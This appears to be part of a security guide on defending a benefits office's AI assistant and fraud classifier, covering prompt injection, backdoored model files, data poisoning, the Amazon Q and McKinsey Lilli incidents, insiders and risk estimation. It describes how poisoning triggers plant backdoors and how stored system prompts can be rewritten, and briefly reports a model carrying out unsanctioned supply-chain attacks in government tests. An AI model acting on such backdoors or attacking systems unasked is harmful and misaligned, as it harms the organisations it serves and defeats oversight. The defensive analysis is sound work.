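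### Separating outside text from the power to act

A more dependable approach is to assume that the model will sometimes follow a hostile instruction, and to limit what it can do when it does. Reddy and Gujral recommend keeping outside emails apart from internal documents and the user's question. They also suggest access rules based on where each piece of text came from. Putting tags around an outside email is a weak form of this separation, because the model may ignore them.

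The benefits office could separate incoming email from its case files and tools more strongly by splitting the assistant into two models. The first reads the email but has no access to case files or tools. It can only fill in fixed fields, such as the claim number, the date and one of ten types of request. Ordinary software checks the fields and passes them to the second model, which can search case files but never sees the email. An attacker could still cause a wrong choice, such as "change of address" instead of "appeal", but couldn't tell the second model to open a neighbour's file. Adding a free-text field would weaken the design, because an attacker's instructions could reach the second model through it.

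The split makes the assistant less useful. An officer could no longer ask whether a landlord's letter agrees with the rest of a case file, because neither model can read both. If 400 staff each ask 20 questions a day and 5% of those questions need both sources, staff would have to answer 400 questions a day by hand, or about one each.

A less drastic rule would take effect only once the assistant has read outside text. For the rest of that conversation, the assistant could open only the sender's case file, and the chat window would load no images or links. The officer could still compare the letter with the file but would have to start a new conversation to ask about anyone else. The rule depends on the software recording where each passage came from. A saved summary of an outside email should also count as outside text, or an attacker could get around the rule by waiting for an officer to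 save one.

The Center for Internet Security recommends giving AI tools only the access they need, reviewing their logs regularly, and requiring a person to approve any action that involves sensitive data or running code. If the benefits office had 1,200 such actions a day and each took 30 seconds to check, approvals would take 10 hours of staff time. An officer who approves hundreds of correct requests may also stop reading them closely.

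Limiting the assistant's access does little to prevent a false summary of the attacker's own documents, because the assistant needs no extra access to write one. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, argues more generally that a control in one part of a system can't detect an attack in another. For example, a firewall that inspects outgoing traffic can't check whether a summary is true. Chu also surveyed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions, so a good benchmark score wouldn't show that the office is safe from false notes in its case files.

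Approval by an officer also fails if the officer sees only a summary that the attacker has influenced. When a payment depends on a document, the office should show the officer the original beside the summary and have them check that the names, dates and amounts match.

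## Compromised components, stolen accounts and insiders

The benefits office deliberately accepts email from claimants, which reaches its assistant. It also brings in software updates, model files and training data, and gives 400 people accounts. An attacker who controls any of these starts inside the boundary, whatever grade of isolation the office has chosen. An ordinary flaw in the software around a model can also let an attacker in.

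### Model files from outside

To install a model, an organisation copies in a file of weights and the software that loads it. Some file formats can hold code as well as numbers. Python's pickle format, long common in machine learning, stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and the computer carries them out while it loads the file. An attacker can add an instruction that starts another program, which then runs with the permissions of whoever loaded the model. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the numbers and a description of their layout.

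A file in a safe format can still contain a bad model. Developers often download models from public hubs, and *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) points out that using a model somebody else trained on poisoned data has the same effect as training on that data yourself. Many poisoning attacks don't change a model's validation results, so the office could test a downloaded model on thousands of ordinary claims and find nothing wrong.

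### A tampered update to Amazon Q

Amazon Q Developer is an AI coding assistant from AWS that programmers can use through an extension to the code editor Visual Studio Code. In July 2025, AWS found that it had released a version of the extension, 1.84.0, that contained an attacker's code.

According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker added code to the extension's GitHub repository using an access token that had broader permissions than it should have. The token was in the configuration of AWS's build software. The release process automatically included the attacker's code in the next version of the extension.

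When a user started the extension, the code ran and tried to call Amazon Q's command-line tool, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government register of software flaws. Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* (2025) reports that the attacker wanted to delete users' files and cloud resources. The victim's own AI assistant was apparently meant to do the deleting. A syntax error made the call fail, and AWS says the code changed nothing in customers' systems. AWS replaced the token, removed the code and released version 1.85.0.

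Customers escaped harm because the attacker made a mistake. An office that installed only official updates would still have received this one, because AWS published it. A digital signature wouldn't have helped either, because it shows who released a file, not who wrote each line of it.

An air gap would have kept version 1.84.0 out only until somebody carried in the next batch of updates. Malicious code that gets in this way can still delete local files, but it can't send files to an attacker without a connection. The Amazon Q code would probably have failed, because the assistant it called relies on Amazon's cloud.

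Software that nobody has tampered with can also be dangerous. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a flaw in the software that runs Amazon Q inside several editors. If a programmer opened a malicious project and agreed to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. SC Media reports that the commands could have stolen the programmer's cloud credentials, and that an attacker might have delivered the project as a fake coding test. AWS learned of the flaw on 20 April 2026 and released a patch on 12 May. An organisation that delays updates for fear of tampering also delays fixes like this one.

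A program that only loads and runs a model rarely needs to open a command line or contact an unfamiliar address, so either is a warning sign. A file is also suspect if its hash, a fingerprint calculated from its contents, differs from the one the publisher lists. Comparing hashes would have missed the Amazon Q code at first, because the tampered file was the official one. AWS later published the hash of version 1.84.0 so that customers could find and remove it.

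### How many poisoned documents a backdoor needs

Because suppliers train language models on web text, anyone who publishes online can try to poison one. Earlier studies assumed the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%, which for a large model is an enormous amount of text.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attacker needs to poison a fixed share of the training data. The researchers came mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models of four sizes from scratch and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred randomly chosen tokens.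 A model that learned the pattern would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

A hundred documents were not enough, but 250 worked on every size of model tested. The measure of success was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict, as gibberish is. An increase of 50 meant noticeably garbled text, and the poisoned models' perplexity rose by more than 200.

The last column below shows how many documents of the same average length, 1,680 tokens, an attacker would have needed to reach 0.1%.

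| Model size (parameters) | Training tokens | Share made up by 250 documents | Documents needed for 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | about 7,000 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | about 24,000 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 83,000 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 155,000 |

Gibberish is a nuisance, and the researchers chose it partly because they could measure it without further training. Anthropic says in its own account of the study that it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, such as writing insecure code.

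Souly and colleagues did test a harmful behaviour during fine-tuning, a later and smaller round of training. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests only when the trigger was present. The attack's success again depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. But fine-tuning data rarely comes straight from the open web, so an attacker would need another way to insert poisoned examples. They could join the outside contractors who often write the data, though there is much less research on how practical that is.

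### Whether poisoning is realistic

*Multi-Faceted Studies on Data Poisoning can Advance LLM Development* (He, Xing and colleagues, 2025) argued some months earlier that poisoning a language model is hard in practice, and that researchers often assume without good reason that an attacker can access the data. Developers filter web text and closely control the data for later training stages, and those stages may dilute anything an attacker plants. Raff and colleagues add that a 2022 survey of poisoning attacks marked none as having happened in real life.

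That last point is weaker than it sounds. Spammers have tried to corrupt what Google's email filter learned, and Raff and colleagues themselves describe how Twitter users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to post racist messages. Both systems kept learning from whatever the public sent them, and the benefits office's classifier also learns from the public, though only once a year.

The objection about access is stronger, and Anthropic partly agrees with it. Anthropic thinks the main obstacle for attackers has always been getting any particular document into the training data, not the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could make the page longer. However, Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and others that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. This would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a public training dataset.

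The evidence on dilution has changed. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, but they didn't test the stages that turn a raw model into an assistant. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested those stages in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. They poisoned 0.1% of the data for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then trained the models on clean data in three further stages to turn them into agents that run commands. The backdoor was meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's script.

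The backdoor survived all three stages. When the trigger was a kind of file path that occurs naturally on the victim's computers, the largest model ran the script at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts. When the trigger was an odd string of characters that the attacker had to plant in the task, the figure was 10.5%. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on ordinary tests, so those tests did not reveal the backdoor.

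But 0.1% of the data in this experiment was roughly 500,000 documents. With 2,500 documents, the backdoor worked on only 1.4% of prompts. That figure is rough, as is the 0.8% from a run with 20 times as many documents, because the first comes from a single training run and the second is lower despite the extra documents. Hu and colleagues tested these smaller amounts only with the odd string, the weaker trigger. Neither study shows that 250 documents can plant a harmful backdoor that survives all of training.

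Filtering poisoned training data may not be enough to stop an attack. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) report an attack that survived 11 data-level defences, including having another model paraphrase every example. They recommend also inspecting the finished model.

The office can do little about its supplier's training data, but it can work out what a backdoor in the assistant could do. A trigger could arrive in an email. If the backdoor produced gibberish, an officer who asked for a summary of that email would probably notice. The script attack would fail because the assistant can't run commands.

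The classifier is an easier target. If 125 people each filed two claims, they would add 250 records to a year's 100,000, or 0.25%. The number 250 comes from work on language models, though, and may not apply to a classifier with 40 features. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of averaging success over randomly selected targets, because some targets are much easier to poison than others. A fraud ring that can choose which kind of claim to protect would prefer an easy one.

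One warning sign is a batch of claims that share an unusual detail for no obvious reason. Another is a sudden change in how a retrained classifier scores one type of claim. The office can look for such changes by running last year's claims through both the old and retrained classifiers and checking the ones whose scores changed most. This won't reveal a backdoor unless some of last year's claims contain the trigger.

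### The break-in to McKinsey's Lilli

The consulting firm McKinsey built Lilli, an internal assistant for its roughly 43,000 employees that answers questions using the firm's own research and documents. On 28 February 2026, an AI agent from CodeWall, a security-testing start-up, found a way into the system behind Lilli.

CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* describes how the agent started with only a domain name, without an account or inside knowledge. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests), 22 of which didn't require a login. One of those 22 saved users' searches to a database and had an SQL injection flaw.

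Programs use SQL to give commands to a database. If a program builds a command by pasting in a user's text, the user can write text that the database treats as part of the command. Lilli's software handled the values in each request safely but pasted the field names directly into the command. If a request had a field called "topic" with the value "pensions", an attacker could have replaced "topic" with SQL. Over 15 attempts, the agent used the database's error messages to work out the command's structure, until the database began to return real data.

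CodeWall says the agent could read and write the whole production database within two hours. Its founder told the news site The Stack that this cost $20 in tokens, and that McKinsey's own tools and outside testers had missed the flaw for more than two years.

CodeWall reports that the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts. The same database held Lilli's system prompts. An attacker could have rewritten them with a single command, though CodeWall doesn't claim to have done so. D'Angelo explains in *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* that when an organisation stores prompts as ordinary editable data, anyone who can write to the database can change the model's behaviour without changing any code.

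Suppose the benefits office stored its system prompt in the same way, and an attacker added "treat letters from this landlord as verified". If each of the 400 staff asks 20 questions a day, the instruction would accompany all 8,000 of them. The model would also give it more weight than anything in a document, so the attacker wouldn't need to send an email and hope that the model obeyed it.

McKinsey (2026) confirmed the vulnerability and said it had fixed the problem within hours. Its investigation, supported by an outside forensics firm, found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised party had accessed client data or confidential client information.

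Kiledjian, a security analyst, examined both accounts in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform* (2026). He finds the flaw credible but thinks CodeWall overstated what it had shown. CodeWall published no screenshots or copies of its requests, so its totals might be records the agent retrieved or just row counts from the database. CodeWall's post also doesn't clearly distinguish between data the agent could have reached, data it opened and data it copied. Its claim that a changed prompt "leaves no log trail" depends on what the target logs, since some organisations would have a record of the change.

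The two companies' statements can both be true, because CodeWall mostly describes what was accessible, while McKinsey describes what somebody accessed. McKinsey's statement also covers only client information, so it doesn't contradict CodeWall's report that the agent saw an employee's identifier. The companies disagree more about the files. CodeWall says direct download addresses were available, while McKinsey, according to CyberMaterial, says the files stayed secure even though their names were visible.

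CodeWall has a commercial reason to make the break-in sound as serious as possible, and The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours* describes the break-in as a calling card for the company. But CodeWall's founder told The Stack that McKinsey had proofread and amended the post before publication. If so, McKinsey had a chance to object to the numbers, but that doesn't confirm them.

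Several signs could reveal a similar attack early. Repeated database errors about nonexistent field names suggest that someone is probing, as does a series of requests from a caller who never logged in. The clearest sign of tampering is a system prompt that differs from the last approved version. The office could check for this automatically every hour.

### Systems left open by mistake

Lilli was meant for employees, but about one in ten of its documented endpoints required no login, so anyone on the internet could send them requests. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* discusses Lilli alongside another case in which a misconfiguration exposed an AI system's data. In that case, the operator had made the damage worse by logging every interaction.

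Such mistakes are easy to make. A developer may copy a model to a test server and open the server to the internet for an afternoon to work from home. Some programs for running models don't require a password by default, because their makers expect them to run on a private machine.

Internet scanning services can list AI servers that accept requests from anyone, but not all of these servers are open by mistake. Some owners leave them open on purpose, and others have forgotten test machines with nothing valuable on them. A scan can also miss a system like Lilli, which had a login page but also 22 other addresses that needed no login.

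The office can measure its own exposure more accurately by listing every endpoint of both AI systems and sending a request to each from a laptop outside the network, without an account. Any useful answer means the endpoint is open. Between tests, logged requests from addresses outside the network suggest that something has changed.

### Insiders and people with their passwords

People use the word "insider" for three rather different problems:

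- Malicious staff misuse access that the organisation gave them, for money or out of resentment.
- Careless staff expose information or access without meaning to.
- Outsiders with staff credentials have stolen, bought or guessed a login. The system treats them as the account's owner.

Compromised components, stolen accounts and insiders can each give an attacker the knowledge or query access that isolation was meant to block. The table shows how this could happen with the office's classifier.

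| Source of access | What the attacker gains | Resulting attack |
|---|---|---|
| A former analyst who remembers the 40 features | Knowledge, but no queries | Grey-box |
| A clerk who runs made-up claims through the scoring tool for money | Scores for chosen claims | Black-box with queries |
| An officer who leaves a spreadsheet of scored claims on a shared drive | Features with their scores | Grey-box |
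| A stolen login from the data team | Weights and training data | White-box |

If someone on the data team leaked the weights, a claimant's evasion attack would achieve 37.5% of the unrestricted effect, up from 22.5% in the earlier surrogate example. The claimant would gain more from being able to test forms at home on the leaked copy and submit only one that the copy passes.

Many insiders have an easier option than attacking the classifier. An officer can approve a false claim, and an IT administrator can change a score in the database. But each of these actions leaves the insider's account name in the claim's records. Leaking a list of the answers that lower the score doesn't leave their name there, and any number of claimants can use the list. Insiders who want to stay hidden therefore have a reason to help someone else attack the classifier.

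Carelessness often comes before a stolen login. The 2026 flaw in Amazon Q worked only if a programmer agreed to trust a stranger's project, and the attacker could then have left with that programmer's cloud credentials. The number of accounts matters as well. Suppose each of the office's 400 staff has a 0.5% chance of giving away their password in a year. If these events are independent, the chance that at least one person does so is

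1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87

The 0.5% figure is invented. Software has credentials too, as the Amazon Q token shows. A service account has no human user, so nobody is likely to notice if it logs in at three in the morning.

There is little evidence on insiders who attack AI systems. The Amazon Q and Lilli incidents both started with outsiders, and the survey by Grosse and colleagues covered only third parties. RAND's security levels for model weights put insiders alongside organised criminal groups, but that is a judgement about what insiders can do, not how often they do it. Published cases would probably undercount the problem because organisations have little reason to publicise a dishonest employee. If a clerk sold 41 scores to a fraud ring, the office would most likely record the result as ordinary benefit fraud. The office's own records of staff who looked up files without a reason are probably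 a better guide to insider risk than the literature on AI.

Such lookups are also one of the better warning signs. An officer who asks the assistant about people outside their caseload may be covering for a colleague, but someone should check. Other signs are made-up claims in the scoring tool, large exports of scored claims, and a login from a new device followed by unusually broad searches. A patient insider can avoid all of these signs by asking only about their own cases, and so can an outsider who uses a stolen account in the same way.

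## Estimating how likely an attack is and what it would cost

The benefits office could face dishonest claims, planted emails, poisoned records and stolen passwords, and it can't spend the same amount on preventing all of them. To set priorities, it needs to estimate how often each attack might happen and how much it would lose. Raff and colleagues use a common formula:

risk exposure = probability of an attack × cost of the attack

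If an attack has a 10% chance of happening in a year and would cost $50,000, the expected loss is $5,000 a year. The office can compare that figure with the yearly cost of a control.

### Ratings by type of attack

Raff and colleagues rate nine combinations of attack and attacker's knowledge:

| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic | Unrealistic | Impractical |
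| Extracting the model or its data | Solvable | Solvable | Impractical |
| Evasion | Realistic, low probability | Realistic, medium probability | Impractical |

"Unrealistic" means that the attack is unlikely unless the defender is negligent. "Impractical" means that the attacker would need so much information that the attack would cost too much. "Solvable" means that ready-made techniques can greatly reduce the risk.

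They rate white-box attacks as impractical because someone who knows everything about a system probably has an easier way to do harm. For example, an intruder who wants to change a patient's diagnosis can edit the medical record instead of subtly altering a scan.

The researchers say the ratings are their own judgement. The ratings apply to an average company, and the benefits office isn't average, because claimants add to its training data every year and its data team could leak the weights.

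Raff and colleagues also argue that attackers are less likely to target an internal model that has no contact with customers than a customer-facing fraud model. The office's classifier is both internal and a fraud model, and dishonest claimants have a good reason to fool it. The argument applies much better to a model that forecasts the office's staffing needs for next month, because no outsider writes its inputs or gains from its mistakes.

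They make exceptions for governments, banks and companies that supply models to others. The office is part of a government, but they include governments because hostile states might attack them, and few states care about housing claims. They include banks because high rewards attract constant attacks, and that reason fits the office better. In one of their cases, a Chinese government tax system used face recognition to check who was submitting invoices. Criminals passed the check with stolen photos and deepfakes and obtained $77 million.

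### When a robust model is worth building

Developers can train a robust model to resist adversarial examples, but it usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs. Raff and colleagues work out how much accuracy is worth giving up, using these quantities:

- A is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- p is the share of inputs that are attacks.
- z is the accuracy that the robust model gives up.
- r is the cost of a successful attack divided by the cost of an ordinary mistake.

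The calculation assumes that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model is as accurate on attacks as on anything else. If an ordinary mistake costs 1, the average cost per input is

ordinary model: (1 − p)(1 − A) + rp

robust model: (1 − p)(1 − A + z) + rp(1 − A + z)

The two models cost the same when

rp(A − z) = (1 − p)z

The left side is what the robust model saves by stopping attacks, and the right side is what its extra mistakes cost. Solving for z gives the largest loss of accuracy worth accepting, before training costs:

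z = rpA / (1 − p + rp)

The paper's general equations don't lead to this result because one leaves out a z and another has a minus sign where there should be a plus. The paper's result for r = 1, z = pA, is still correct.

The table shows the largest acceptable loss, in percentage points, for a model that is 95% accurate.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
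| 1% | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |
| 0.1% | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 0.01% | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| 0.001% | 0.00095 | 0.0095 | 0.095 |

Raff and colleagues think r = 1 is unrealistic. Someone who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, while a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad, so the costs can differ by orders of magnitude. At r = 100, the office should accept a loss of up to 48 points if 1% of claims are attacks, but less than a tenth of a point if 0.001% are. The office can estimate r from its records of overpayments and recovered money, but it has no such records for p, which affects the decision most.

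The formula favors the robust model because it assumes that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds. If only a share s of attacks succeed, s − (1 − A) replaces A in the numerator. At r = 100 and p = 0.1%, a success rate of 33% lowers the acceptable loss from 8.6 points to about 2.5.

Using one accuracy figure for all inputs is also misleading, because every attack on the classifier is a fraudulent claim. Suppose that, without any attack, the classifier misses 1,200 of the 3,000 fraudulent claims among the 100,000. It could still be 95% accurate overall while missing 40% of fraud. A robust version that was no better at spotting ordinary fraud would also miss about 40% of the attacks, so it would save much less than the formula suggests.

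Training a robust model can take 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computing, according to Raff and colleagues. That matters for a large image model but much less for a classifier with 40 features, which takes little computing to train. For the office, the main drawback would be the lost accuracy.

### Evidence from a phishing detector

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm from AI, for evidence that criminals use the attack methods researchers publish. They found no real incident caused by an adversarial example.

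The researchers then obtained data from a security company that uses deep learning to detect phishing pages. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 samples, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the phishing pages among them were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They examined a small subset of the rest and found tricks that attackers have known for decades.

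The companion website to *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* has screenshots of 100 "evasive" pages. These appear to be the cropped, masked or blurred pages that the NIST taxonomy mentions. The researchers chose a subset to study, so 100 out of 9,000 isn't an attack rate.

The sample also leaves out the most successful attacks. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains that a detector of this kind measures how closely a page resembles the websites of well-known brands. It flags close imitations as phishing, treats pages with little resemblance as harmless, and queues those in between for a person to check. If an attacker alters a page enough that the detector finds little resemblance, the page never enters the queue, so a study of the queue can't count it.

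Most of the pages that Draganovic and colleagues received from the queue were "poorly crafted". But in their experiment with 126 people, some of the better ones fooled most participants, including IT experts.

The benefits office has the same blind spot. Officers review claims with high scores, and a successful evasion attack produces a low one.

Apruzzese and colleagues also studied a 2021 contest in which teams tried to get phishing pages past a hidden detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries and the third-placed team used 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. The third-placed team submitted its solution first and the winners last, so the attack with more queries may have taken less time. A claimant can't make 320 queries, but a former fraud officer who knows what investigators look for might not need many.

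Real attackers may compute gradients, but the researchers said they "cannot prove it (yet)". Whether they do matters little for estimating p, because a claimant who changes the rent from 600 to 612 on a hunch is also attacking the classifier. Evidence that attackers use simple methods is therefore not evidence that attacks are rare.

### Counts from incident databases

The number of recorded attacks on AI depends heavily on what counts as an attack. Tuovinen and Halunen (2024), in *What Is an AI Vulnerability, and Why Should We Care?*, searched six databases in November 2023 for confirmed cases in which someone deliberately exploited a weakness in an AI component and did real harm. Six incidents met all the conditions, another 27 met them in part, and eight had too little detail to judge.

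*Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) used a looser method, and its keyword search of the AI Incident Database alone returned 254 attacks from 2018 to 2024. Grosse and others, in *When Your AI Becomes a Target*, counted 32 AI security incidents by combining earlier reports with newly collected ones. *Position* (2024), a proposal for reporting such incidents, says they "seem not to occur widely", but it cites Grosse's research for this, so it isn't independent evidence.

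None of these numbers can be turned into a probability of attack. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, and *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) reports 1,366 by March 2026. Dividing 254 by 1,130 gives about 22%, which is roughly the share of recorded incidents that matched a search for attacks. The office needs the share of AI systems that suffer an attack, which can't be calculated from the database because it doesn't count the systems that had no incident.

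The largest recent dataset is in Lambros and Wilson's *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*. Both help lead a project at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes rankings of software security risks. They used language models to sort 6,639 public records by type of risk and compared the result with the votes of about 29 practitioners.

The practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it came twelfth in the incident data, with a plausible range from fourth to eighteenth. Overall agreement between the two rankings was 0.20, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The uncertainty range included zero, so the agreement may be no better than chance.

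Lambros and Wilson suggest that prompt injection ranks low because organisations actively defend against it, so fewer successful attacks become public. Another likely reason is that 6,297 of the records come from databases of software flaws, which list each flaw once, however many attacks use it. EchoLeak, for example, has one entry. The records are therefore better evidence of which flaws researchers find than of how often attackers exploit them. For poisoning, Lambros and Wilson judged the data too weak to use and relied entirely on the votes.

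### What the lack of reports could mean

Tuovinen and Halunen offer four explanations for finding so few incidents. Attacks may be rare, victims may not report them, reports may not reach the databases, or a search may miss the reports. For an internal system, it is at least as plausible that the victim never notices the attack. For example, if a claimant's altered form gets past the classifier, the office pays the claim and has no sign that it was unusual.

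Invented numbers show how much these losses could matter. Suppose attackers target internal AI systems 1,000 times in a year. Victims notice 10% of the attacks and report 5% of those. The databases record half of the reports, and a search finds half of the records:

1,000 × 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25

If there were 1,000 attacks and a search found 1.25 incidents on average, it would find none about 29% of the time. If there were only 10 attacks, it would find none about 99% of the time, so an empty search is about 3.4 times as likely with 10 attacks as with 1,000. Someone who initially thought the two numbers equally likely should then be only slightly more than three-quarters confident in the lower one.

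A search that found nothing would be stronger evidence about public systems than about internal ones, because the journalists, users and researchers who submit reports to the AI Incident Database can see what happens on a public website. Of the six incidents that met all of Tuovinen and Halunen's conditions, five involved Twitter, Facebook, TikTok or a public software library, and the sixth was the Chinese tax fraud. None appears to have involved a system that only staff could use.

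The lack of reported attacks probably does reflect, in part, a lack of attacks. Amy Chang, who leads AI threat research at Cisco, attributes this more to economics and opportunity than to technical difficulty. In a Japanese-language interview (田渕, 2026, *AIは何度も話しかけると“落ちる” ガードレール突破検証で分かった最も安全なLLM*), she says that poisoning data or tampering with a model requires high-level access, and that ordinary criminals prefer attacks that pay quickly. State-backed attackers may be active but try to stay hidden.

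Chang also describes criminals who abused Meta's AI support bot to take over valuable Instagram accounts and made more than $1 million. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has a commercial interest in the threat. Her example still fits the economic argument, because the criminals used a service that was open to them and could sell what they stole.

### Cheaper break-ins

Apruzzese and colleagues argue that real attackers choose the easiest way to reach their goal. For a dishonest claimant, that is usually to lie on the form and hope the claim is paid. This is a good reason to expect few sophisticated attacks on the classifier, but overall losses won't necessarily be smaller, because attackers can still steal money by simpler methods.

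The argument also depends on what each route costs, and AI is making some routes cheaper. Suppose a fraud ring could gain $250,000 by breaking into the office's network and has a 5% chance of getting in, so an attempt is worth $12,500 on average. Hiring skilled hackers for $30,000 would lose money, but running an AI agent for $500 would be profitable even if the agent were only a fifth as likely to succeed. The break-in to Lilli reportedly cost $20, though that figure leaves out the cost of building the agent and of any failed attempts on other targets.

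The UK AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026). A supply-chain attack reaches its victim through software the victim trusts, as the tampered Amazon Q update did. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model completed such an attack without being asked in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber safeguards for Astra.

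The test measured what the model did without instructions, so it doesn't show how often a criminal using the model would succeed, or at what cost. A simulation may also be easier to attack than a real network. But a model that completes the attack in more than a quarter of runs has skills that a fraud ring would once have had to hire people for.

AI systems have broken into real organisations too. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic found that its models had breached three organisations during similar tests. Both companies had far more computing power than a typical criminal.

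If break-ins become easier, attacks on the classifier could become either rarer or more common. Intruders, like insiders, could change records directly instead of attacking the classifier, or they could copy its weights to help claimants evade it. Raff and colleagues rated white-box attacks as impractical largely because such attacks require a break-in first, so this rating may become outdated. They also argue that if a company improves only its ordinary security, adversarial attacks will eventually become the easiest route.

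AI also helps attackers who never break in. Chang says it makes up for a lack of skill. A claimant could ask a chatbot to write 50 differently worded emails or the code for training a surrogate model.

### Ranges for the benefits office

With evidence this weak, the office should estimate ranges. For evasion of the classifier, it might use the following:

- Attacks per year: 10 to 1,000, or 0.01% to 1% of claims.
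- Share that succeed only because of the altered answers: 5% to 50%.
- Loss per success: $1,000 to $10,000.

These are guesses, and the office should record who made them and why. Multiplying the low ends gives $500 a year, and multiplying the high ends gives $5 million. Both results are unlikely because each requires all three guesses to be wrong in the same direction.

A better method is to measure each range in factors of ten. The first range spans two factors of ten and the others span one each. If the guesses are independent, and each is as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the combined range spans

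√(2² + 1² + 1²) ≈ 2.4 factors of ten

centred on $50,000. If the office is 90% confident in each guess, it can be 90% confident that the yearly exposure is between about $3,000 and $840,000. The number of attacks accounts for two-thirds of the uncertainty, measured as variance.

If the guesses follow the bell-shaped curve that the method assumes on this scale, the average is about $217,000. This is higher than the middle of the range because a few very bad possibilities pull the average up. An office that budgeted $50,000 would set aside too little.

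The same method gives ranges for the other main risks:

| Risk | Attempts per year | Chance that each works | Loss per success | Exposure per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of the classifier | 10 to 1,000 | 5% to 50% | $1,000 to $10,000 | $3,000 to $840,000 |
| False summary caused by an email | 5 to 500 | 0.5% to 10% | $1,000 to $10,000 | $200 to $70,000 |
| File theft caused by an email | 1 to 100 | 0.1% to 5% | $10,000 to $1 million | $200 to $320,000 |
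| Break-in or stolen account | Not estimated | 1% to 20% per year | $100,000 to $10 million | $3,000 to $700,000 |

The ranges overlap so much that the office can't confidently rank the four risks. They also describe averages over many years. A break-in might cost nothing for nine years and $1 million in the tenth.

The office can narrow the first range by checking claims itself. Raff and colleagues recommend regular random audits of a model's predictions, partly because they put a limit on p. If the office thoroughly investigates n random claims and finds no attacks, it can be 95% confident that p is below the value at which

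(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is about 3/n. An audit of 3,000 claims that found nothing would put p below about 0.1%, or 100 attacks a year. The exposure from evasion would then be between about $2,000 and $120,000. If investigators would recognise only half of the altered claims, the limit on p doubles to 0.2%.

At an hour per claim and $30 an hour, this audit would cost $90,000, although it would also find ordinary fraud and mistakes. The office still might not know whether to build a robust classifier. Suppose the robust version would lose two points of accuracy and a successful attack costs 100 times as much as an ordinary mistake. The office would break even at p ≈ 0.02%, and to be confident that p was lower, it would need to audit about 14,000 claims without finding an attack. That would cost about $420,000, more than three times the top of the narrowed range.

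## Choosing controls and testing that they hold

A control is worthwhile if it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs. The benefits office can estimate its losses only within wide ranges, but it can determine much more precisely which attacks a control should stop, and it can test whether the control stops them.

### Official technical guidance

The US National Security Agency (NSA) and six partner agencies wrote *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) for organisations that use their own premises or a private cloud to run AI systems built by someone else. Neither of the office's systems fits that description exactly, because the office built the classifier itself and a supplier runs the assistant's language model. But most of the advice is ordinary computer security and applies to both.

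In May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. It lists the 2024 guidance as further reading and doesn't replace it. The agencies advise organisations to use AI agents only for low-risk tasks that don't involve sensitive information. The office's assistant reads claimants' files, so this advice is a reason not to let it send email or change records by itself.

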